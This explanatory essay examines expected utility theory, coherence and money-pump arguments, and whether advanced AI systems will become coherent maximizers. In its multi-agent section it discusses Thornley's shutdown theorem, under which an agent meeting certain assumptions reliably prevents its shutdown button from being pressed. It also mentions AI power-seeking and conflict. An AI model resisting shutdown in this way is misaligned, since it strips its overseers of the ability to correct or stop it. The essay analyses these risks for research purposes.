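# How AI risk analysis changes when agents are not coherent expected utility maximizers

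## Expected utility maximization and the ways an agent can fall short of it

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, according to one utility function (a number for how much the agent wants each outcome) and one set of probabilities. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, and has been economists' standard model of a rational decision-maker since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence borrowed it from economists. When they ask whether AI systems working for rival companies would cooperate or fight, or whether a system would let its operators switch it off, they often give each system a utility function and work out what a maximizer would do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues,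 2024) lists the idea among four assumptions that dominate work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

People often fail to maximize expected utility, and researchers disagree about whether advanced AI systems will come any closer. An agent can fall short in several unrelated ways, and these can affect the analysis differently. For example, a result about bargaining with an agent that has no preference between two settlements may not hold for one that changes its mind overnight.

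### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An agent weakly prefers A to B if it finds A at least as desirable as B. If it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, it strictly prefers A. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

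EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

An agent's utilities come from its preferences over lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can find her utility for Bangkok by raising the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. She would therefore choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 60% chance of Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 0.6, but would choose the lottery if the chance were 80%.

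The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. Amsterdam could just as well have utility 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. So a second traveller might have the same numbers but care far less about where she goes, and the theory gives no basis for adding the two women's utilities or trading one off against the other. This is a problem when an AI system has to serve several people at once.

### The four axioms and the theorem

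In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit the formula. There are four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.
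- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

Continuity, the least familiar of these axioms, requires an agent to accept a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, in return for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but they will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. An agent that ranks one kind of harm absolutely above every other consideration violates the axiom. Tests on a fixed list of options cannot detect this violation, because, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, continuity places no restriction on preferences over a finite set.

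The von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom is easily confused with the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the condition that adding a third option should not change the choice between the first two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores AI models on the latter condition. The models do worse on it than on anything else in the study, but their low scores are not evidence about whether they satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom.

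By the representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. If even one axiom fails, no utility function can reproduce the agent's preferences in this way.

The theorem can apply to an agent that calculates nothing. The agent may run on habit or on a neural network nobody understands, so long as its preferences are ordered as if it had calculated expected utilities. It can want anything, including money, power or other people's welfare. As Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*, the theorem also contains no claim that an agent will lose out by breaking an axiom. That claim needs a further argument, usually a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less of what it values.

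A subtler gap is that the theorem takes a set of outcomes as given, and its implications depend on how finely an analyst distinguishes them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that if outcomes may be whole histories of actions, expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour. For example, a robot arm that jerks about at random has maximized its utility if the exact sequence of jerks it produced is assigned utility 1 and every other sequence 0. The forecast that advanced AI will maximize expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour until someone specifies what the utilities are assigned to.

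The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as in a casino. In 1954 Leonard Savage removed that restriction by deriving both the utilities and the probabilities from the agent's preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. His system replaces independence with the "sure-thing principle", under which an agent comparing two acts ignores the states in which both have the same result.

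### How agents depart from the standard

An agent's preferences can be incomplete without being incoherent. In an example from Thornley, you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. But you may well still have no preference, in which case you have a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly. Your preferences then violate completeness, but they don't conflict with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" that completeness was a suitable idealization.

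The usual way to model gaps in an agent's preferences is to give it several utility functions and say that it weakly prefers A to B only when all of them rank A at least as high as B. Gaps are hard to see from outside because the agent still has to choose between options it doesn't rank. On the view that preferences are just dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes agents that first narrow their options to those that no other option beats, then pick among them by some secondary criterion, often partly at random. An observer who saw only the final choices could easily take them for mistakes.

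Cyclic preferences are a more serious failure. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has conflicting preferences, which violate transitivity. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported a case in 1969 using five lotteries. The first gave a 7/24 chance of $5, and each later lottery raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4. Many of his subjects preferred each lottery to the next, yet preferred the last to the first. Tversky argued that they went by the prize when the difference in probability was too small to notice, but took probability into account when comparing the first and last lotteries, where the difference was obvious. Each small step they rejected would have raised their average winnings, which climb from about $1.46 for the first lottery to $1.83 for the last. Researchers still dispute how common such cycles are in people.

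One difficulty in identifying incoherent preferences is that random choices can also produce cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model judging three military targets. Striking the first makes civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second damages allies' tanks, and striking the third destroys a religious site. The model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, with a respectable justification each time. An agent that tossed a fair coin for each comparison would also produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, even though it has no moral ranking to be inconsistent about. The study therefore tests models' choices against probabilistic versions of transitivity instead of counting single cycles.

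The classic violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 asked about two choices:

| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| First choice, option 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice, option 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Second choice, option 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people take option 1 and then option 4. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects made the choices Allais described. No utility function fits both choices. If "nothing" has a utility of 0, preferring option 1 means that u($1m) exceeds 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m), so 0.11·u($1m) is greater than 0.10·u($5m). Preferring option 4 means the opposite, that 0.10·u($5m) is greater than 0.11·u($1m). The two choices differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options share, which is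 $1m in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, that shared outcome should make no difference. It does to most people, because in the first choice option 1 guarantees $1m while option 2 carries a 1% chance of nothing.

One reply is that the table misdescribes the outcomes. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just ending up with nothing, and if the two count as different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes this precise, for a variant with prizes of 4,000 and 3,000, by letting an agent care about what would have happened under the other choice as well as what did happen. The reply is fair for a person who actually feels the regret. But the same reply can explain away any violation of any axiom because, as with the robot arm, an analyst with enough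 freedom in describing outcomes can make everything a maximizer.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows a different aversion, to unknown probabilities. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities explains both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't address them because they take probabilities as given. One model of such an agent keeps a set of probability assignments that fit the evidence and judges each bet by its worst case. In the worst case, red has a 1/3 chance of winning and black has none, while "black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance and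 "red or yellow" only 1/3, so the model reproduces both preferences.

An agent's preferences may also change with how the options are described, or over time. A patient might agree to an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuse when told that 10 in 100 die. Both descriptions are of the same lottery, so she has no single attitude to it that a utility function could represent. Ulysses' preferences change over time. He wants to hear the sirens and still get home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. His preferences before and during the song may each satisfy all four axioms, but they conflict with each other. He gets home by using backward induction, predicting what he would choose later and planning around it.

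An agent can also have coherent preferences but fail to act on them reliably. A chess player who blunders away her queen still wanted to win. Limits on computation, memory or information cause such errors, and choice under those limits is called bounded rationality. The model that AI researchers use most often makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliable the agent is. With two options of utility 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and over 99% at β = 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that random noise is the wrong model of human error, which is largely systematic. People settle for the first option that is good enough, and they misjudge high and low probabilities in predictable directions. The difference matters for prediction because random errors tend to average out over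 many decisions, while a fixed bias does not.

Finally, an agent may have no stable preferences. For example, a chatbot might recommend whichever of two plans appears first in the question. It has no underlying ranking of the plans for the order to distort, though one could still call this a framing effect. Real systems may fall anywhere between this and having a stable ranking.

### Two kinds of risk aversion, and error-incoherence

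A risk-averse agent may or may not maximize expected utility. Suppose an agent does, and its utility for money is the square root of the amount. This function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as the utility of a guaranteed $25. The agent therefore prefers any guaranteed amount above $25 to the toss, even though the toss pays $50 on average. This preference is risk-averse but consistent with the axioms of expected utility theory.

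Concavity cannot explain Allais's choices, because the contradiction above holds for any utility function whatever. To explain them one has to change how the probabilities enter. In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let the agent square its probabilities. Then:

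- option 1 is worth 1, and option 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent takes the certain million;
- option 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and option 4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so the agent now takes the gamble.

An expected utility maximizer with the same three utilities takes the gamble both times (expected utilities of 1.09 against 1, and 0.20 against 0.11). The two agents value the outcomes equally and differ only in their attitude to risk, a difference that expected utility theory does not represent. Some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, think the other agent's attitude is rational.

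Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between attempts instead of a consistent bias. It does not measure attitudes to risk or any other feature of the model's preferences. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that answers 90 every time has an error-incoherence of zero. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an error-incoherence of 100%, though its average squared error is the same. Error-incoherence is therefore poor evidence of incoherent preferences, and vice versa. A model with cyclic preferences could score zero if it went round the cycle the same way every time, and a model with coherent preferences could score high if its mistakes varied between attempts.

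### When there is more than one agent

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In this example, two companies each have an AI agent that draws on a shared pool of computing power. Each agent can either share the pool or take as much as possible. The first number in each cell is the first agent's utility, and the second is the other agent's.

| | Second agent shares | Second agent grabs |
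|---|---|---|
| First agent shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First agent grabs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an option that does at least as well for an agent as any other, given what the other agent does. In this table, grabbing is always the best response, since it yields 4 rather than 3 if the other agent shares and 1 rather than 0 if the other agent grabs. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, and the only equilibrium here is for both agents to grab. Switching from that to mutual sharing would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, but neither agent can bring it about alone.

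A credible commitment could get both agents to share. This is a promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe, either because the agent has restricted its own later choices or because it will want to follow through. If the first agent can show that it will copy whatever the second one does, the second gets 3 by sharing and 1 by not sharing, so it shares.

Each of these terms relies on the axioms in some way. An agent with cyclic preferences over three moves may have no best response, because for each move there is another it prefers. An agent with preferential gaps may have several moves to which it prefers no alternative, without being indifferent between them. When an agent is unsure what the other agent will do, finding a best response normally means computing expected utilities, which assumes the independence axiom.

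A theorem about shutdown illustrates how to track these dependencies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the six assumptions Elliott Thornley used to prove it in 2024. The theorem is about an agent that can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not vary with the menu of options, and it prefers a higher chance of getting what it prefers. It also obeys a weak relative of independence, so shifting probability between outcomes it finds equally good does not change how it ranks a lottery. It plans by backward induction, and it does not mind tampering with the button in itself. If such an agent prefers some lottery it expects with the button unpressed to one it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed.

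The theorem assumes neither completeness nor continuity, so it applies to far more than expected utility maximizers, and showing that real AI systems are not maximizers is not enough to dismiss it. But it yields no prediction for an agent that has a preferential gap between every such pair of lotteries, because that agent never meets the theorem's condition. Arguments that AI systems will fail to coordinate, fight one another or seek power should likewise be checked for which axiom each conclusion depends on and how much of the conclusion still holds for an agent that violates that axiom.

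## Whether exploitation or competition would make advanced AI maximize expected utility

If advanced AI systems were bound to satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it would hardly matter which conclusions fail without them. The best-known reason for expecting this is the coherence argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Omohundro's illustration is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time in taxis. The general argument is:

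1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about, and better off in none, than another strategy it could have followed.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, or at least act as if they did.

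The case for premise 2 is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will drop the ones that aren't. Wasting resources is incompetent, so these efforts should remove the tendency to do it. Yudkowsky grants that no agent can compute perfectly coherent choices in complicated problems, but he expects a very capable system's remaining failures to be too subtle for people to notice, so it would still look to us like an expected utility maximizer.

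### Pumping an agent with cyclic preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a penny to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 cent |
| 2 | C | B | 2 cents |
| 3 | B | A | 3 cents |

The agent now has what it started with, less three cents, and it will happily go round again.

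An agent with foresight can avoid this particular swindle. Suppose it knows that three offers are coming and that the trader will leave if it refuses one. It can predict that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A. Since it prefers C to A, it refuses the second offer. It ends up with C after paying one penny, which it prefers to having kept A.

But even an agent that plans ahead can lose money in a different sequence of choices. The agent first chooses between taking A minus a penny and moving on. If it moves on, it can take B or move on again to a final choice between C and A. At the last step it would take C. Foreseeing this, it would take B at the step before, because it prefers B to C. Foreseeing that, it takes A minus a penny at the start, because it prefers even that to B. It has paid a penny for something it could have had free by moving on twice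 and choosing A. The agent knew the whole sequence in advance, so the loss wasn't due to ignorance. The argument against cyclic preferences is therefore fairly strong, at least for an agent that cannot commit to a plan.

Violations of independence are harder to exploit. Yudkowsky's example uses a variant of Allais's choices, in which a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. She gets nothing if a coin lands heads, and whichever option a switch is set to if it lands tails. The switch starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set it to the 90% chance of $5 million, because this gives her a 45% chance of $5 million overall instead of a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to switch back. She would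 have done better to leave the switch alone, however the coin landed.

She loses money for nothing only if she fails to look ahead. If she foresees that she will switch back, she can refuse to pay the first penny. Or she can pay it and resolve not to switch back. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives more careful money pumps for independence and transitivity, but he says they assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Much of the coherence argument therefore depends on whether an agent can be exploited because its preferences are incomplete.

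### What the theorems assume

Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to a large family of "coherence theorems" with real proofs. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, includes two kinds of result in this family. Some show that an agent without a consistent ranking must be following a dominated strategy. Others show only that if an agent's choices or beliefs have certain properties, a certain mathematical structure can represent them.

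Thornley checked the theorems that writers on AI risk usually cite and found none that establishes premise 1. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, those of Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey contain no claim about losses. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But they constrain only beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey those laws can still have cyclic preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, since it shows that a policy escapes domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it applies only to an agent whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

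Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley replies that Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C violates transitivity, even though it has no cycle to exploit.

In the dispute that followed, one commenter offered a proof that if an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and no series of switches that returns it to its starting point costs it money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter agreed that giving the agent a price for every pair of states assumes completeness. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left an assumption unstated when they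 put the mathematics into English. This hardly matters for predicting AI systems, because either way someone has to give a reason to expect complete preferences.

### The pump for incomplete preferences

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that might supply one. An agent holds A and prefers it to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A. It has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and A-minus. In the earlier example, A could be the Fabergé egg with a dollar, B the wedding album, and A-minus the egg on its own. A trader offers B for A, then A-minus for B, and the agent has no preference against either trade. If it makes both, it has lost a dollar.

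Thornley answers that this agent, unlike one with cyclic preferences, can make or refuse either trade without acting against any preference. It can therefore protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it will not trade the album for the egg alone.

Thornley argues that following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, so long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down A in order to reach a choice between B and C. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences if it excluded B for being worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes less than B. But by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

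A critic replying under Thornley's post proposed another money pump to argue that an agent's preferences must be complete. Whenever the agent has no preference between two goods, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and the agent would presumably not object. Thornley replied that an agent with the rule would object to the swap that left it with something worse than it had given up. The critic then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is not a maximizer but avoids dominated strategies. Another commenter suggested an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it has at least as many apples and as many bananas, and more of one of them. Such an agent might swap three apples and two bananas for one apple and five bananas. It would then refuse to trade for two apples and two bananas, because that is worse than its first basket,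 but it could accept two apples and three bananas.

Another attempt used the agent that prefers A to B and B to C, with a gap between A and C. Offered a choice of A or C, the agent may take C, then pay a penny to get B and another penny to get A. This also fails if the agent knows which trades it will be offered, because it can foresee that taking C leads to A minus two cents, so it takes A at once.

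These defences depend heavily on knowing the trades in advance, which real agents seldom do. An agent without that knowledge might turn down A for B, then find that B is gone and only worse versions of A remain. This is weak evidence for completeness, because a maximizer that doesn't know what is coming can be unlucky in the same way. The rule also requires a memory. If two copies of an agent each hold the wedding album, but only one gave up an egg and a dollar for it, they will respond differently to the same offer of an egg. A maximizer needs no such record, and some of Thornley's critics argue that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, there is a simpler and equally capable agent without them. If training favours simple agents, that might be a better argument for completeness than any money-pump argument.

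Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It discards any plan that it likes less than another available plan, and any plan it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It may then follow any remaining plan that was not already worse than some other plan when it made an earlier choice. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. His proof assumes something weaker than full transitivity, namely that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The agent with the egg meets this condition, but the agent in the taxi does not.

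An agent following such a rule might gradually come to behave like a maximizer, as each choice excludes more of its later options. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, placed equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. Petersen also considers agents that discover options they had not thought of. If an agent can compare options within groups but not between them, he proves that at least one option per group remains open to arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent has made. His proof does not cover chance events.

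A critic of Petersen's paper objected that the agent it describes simply completes its preferences at the start. The agent picks a plan, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This objection has some force if we only care what the agent does after it picks, for example, when we want to know whether it will let us switch it off. But anyone predicting the agent's behavior before it picks has no single utility function to work from.

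Thornley's conclusion is more modest than his title suggests. He argues only against the idea that the threat of exploitation would turn a capable agent with incomplete preferences into an expected utility maximizer. In the discussion, he allowed that people who built the most powerful agent they could, with little understanding of it, might well end up with something close to a maximizer.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

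Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects premise 1 for a different reason, which is that nobody has a money pump for continuity. Consider an agent so averse to some disaster that it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, and the same penny to avoid a 1% chance, or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but the penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent suffers no guaranteed loss. An AI system might behave like this if its designers had it count each person's suffering equally and it thought that infinitely many people might suffer. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose, which is to predict how AI systems will behave, but he doesn't argue the point.

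On premise 2, he argues that an agent gains nothing from being immune to swindles that nobody attempts. To money-pump an AI system, somebody has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and own the goods it wants to trade for. Anyone who meets these conditions probably has easier methods. Fraudsters lie to their victims, and employers use their economic power to underpay people. These methods work just as well on someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

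However, the benefit may be larger for AI systems than for people. A customer can privately ask a commercial model thousands of questions, find any cycle in its preferences, and then exploit that cycle in trades with every other copy of the model. This is harder to do with people, who rarely agree to answer so many questions and have no copies.

Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Effort spent making its preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it finance, which might protect its money better. Computing the choice that maximizes expected utility is intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail, so the agent would have to approximate that choice or represent the world in less detail. An AI system may even have reason not to make its successor's preferences consistent. Suppose the system has the cyclic preferences described above and makes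 its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, but the original system prefers C to A, so by the original's standards the successor is wasting money.

Bales also offers evidence from organisations. On a three-person board, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board votes by majority, it has cyclic preferences even though each member's preferences are consistent. Companies have long faced fierce competition, yet many still decide by majority vote. The cycle probably does little damage because the members would notice if a supplier tried to exploit it twice. The example therefore supports Bales's weaker conclusion better than it supports rejecting premise 2 outright. He thinks that optimization will push AI systems towards approximating maximizers, mainly in situations that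 they often meet or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. If so, we could not assume that they would approximate maximizers in rare situations, such as a first serious conflict with another AI system.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if AI systems did maximize expected utility, we might learn little from it, because any behaviour fits some utility function, even the jerking of a robot arm. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this point against the coherence argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He uses "goal-directed" in roughly its ordinary sense, which includes pursuing similar results in different situations and gathering resources to achieve them. An agent can satisfy all the axioms without being goal-directed in this sense.

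To say that a money pump leaves an agent worse off, we have to assume that the agent cares about what it ends up with and not about how it got there. None of the axioms contains that assumption. Bales describes an agent that starts with an apple and pays a penny each time to swap it for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case it was no more exploited than a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

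In a later comment, Shah asked readers to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything. Probabilities no longer matter there, so the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Nobody would conclude from that alone that the system will take over the world. Yet if AI is dangerous in an uncertain world, it ought to be dangerous in this one too, so the danger must come from which outcomes the system ranks highly.

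One critic replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and a system that runs in circles gets worse results, so training would remove any preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect systems that care about outcomes, and it has become more relevant as developers train models to complete long tasks. But, as another commenter answered, it is an extra premise about training. If training makes AI systems care about outcomes, the argument for danger depends mostly on that fact, and would even if the systems had a few preferential gaps.

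Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that no behaviour is logically inconsistent with maximizing expected utility, but points out that we can forecast behaviour using probabilities alone. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its internal preferences and beliefs, regardless of how an observer could interpret its behaviour. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one because they like it there and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both are behaving the same way, but only the second couple is likely to drive off once they settle their argument.

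Her example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. One can invent a utility function that these choices maximize. But if the assistant only wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time it compares them, it has a reason to change.

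Grace lists three ways such a reason might make agents more coherent. An agent might notice the conflict and reform its own preferences. The people or processes that produce it might make it more coherent so that it succeeds. Or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects reform to leave an agent with a more consistent version of its earlier preferences. For example, an agent that trades anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of swaps. It would also tend to become more goal-directed, since it would waste less effort working against itself.

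This argument is more plausible than the original because it claims less. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. But she adds that the human example tells us little about machines, because computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* limits the claim further, to agents with preferences that their own choices might frustrate. One critic complained that Grace never explains what counts as a preference inside an agent, as opposed to a pattern in its behaviour. Without that explanation, it is hard to say which systems are under this pressure, though researchers can at least test how consistent language models' choices are.

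Her argument also suggests that the pressure should do more to remove cycles than preferential gaps, though both depart from the axioms. A cycle is a conflict that an agent might want to resolve, whereas an agent that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing by keeping a gap.

### What competition selects for

Grace's competitive route resembles a claim economists have made since the 1950s, that firms which fail to maximize profits go out of business, so the survivors behave as if they maximized. Later economists worked out when a similar claim holds for traders in financial markets. The main results come from Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006).

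In their basic model, traders can buy and sell claims to consumption after any possible history of events. Each trader maximizes expected utility, discounting the future by a factor β per period. A trader will buy a claim until the benefit of a little more consumption in that history, weighted by how likely she thinks the history is and how far off it is, is in proportion to the price. All the traders face the same prices, so for any two traders i and j, after a history h lasting t periods:

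uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = k × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × pⱼ(h)/pᵢ(h)

Here u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption, p(h) is the probability that the trader gave to the history, and k is a constant. If the two traders are equally patient and only i has accurate beliefs, then pⱼ(h)/pᵢ(h) shrinks towards zero as events unfold. Because the total amount to consume is limited, j's consumption must also shrink towards zero. The trader with accurate beliefs ends up with practically everything, whatever their attitudes to risk.

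For example, suppose the events are tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One trader knows this and the other thinks the coin is fair. On a logarithmic scale, the first trader's advantage grows by an average of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020, per toss. If both have logarithmic utility and start out equally rich, the first typically consumes about 2.7 times as much as the second after 50 tosses, and about 24,000 times as much after 500.

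The result reverses if the misinformed trader is patient enough. If her discount factor is 0.98 and the other trader's is 0.95, she gains about 0.031 per toss from patience, which outweighs the 0.020 she loses through her mistake. Blume and Easley also show that the result can fail when traders can't trade claims on every possible event. A trader who is wrongly optimistic about her investments may then save more and drive out one whose beliefs are correct.

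A more basic limitation is that every trader in the model already maximizes expected utility. The theorem is about which beliefs survive, so it can't show that markets eliminate agents with incomplete or cyclic preferences. In an earlier paper, *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Blume and Easley allowed other investment rules and found that irrational rules can survive while rational ones are eliminated.

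Suppose two gamblers can bet on heads with the same coin, at even odds, as often as they like. The first maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to her wealth, so she bets everything on each toss. She has a 99.4% chance of losing it all within ten tosses. The second follows a rule of thumb and bets a fifth of her money each time, and her wealth grows by about 2% per toss in the long run. A maximizer with logarithmic utility would bet the same way, so competition favours behaviour that matches a particular utility function in this kind of decision. But the second gambler's survival doesn't depend on whether she can rank unrelated things, such as a Fabergé egg and a wedding album.

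Competition between AI systems would probably favour those that predict accurately and avoid ruin, for similar reasons. But buyers choose AI systems for many qualities besides how fast the systems accumulate wealth, and a developer can keep a loss-making system running for years.

Traders in these models also take prices as given, whereas bargainers respond to each other. In Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi's *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (2003), some bargainers are rational, and others demand a fixed share and accept nothing less. The model subtracts an amount, which may be tiny, from rational bargainers' payoffs because being rational takes more sophistication. Abreu and Sethi show that no population made up entirely of rational bargainers is stable, because a newcomer who insists on the share that rational bargainers would have agreed to anyway gets the same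 deal without the deduction.

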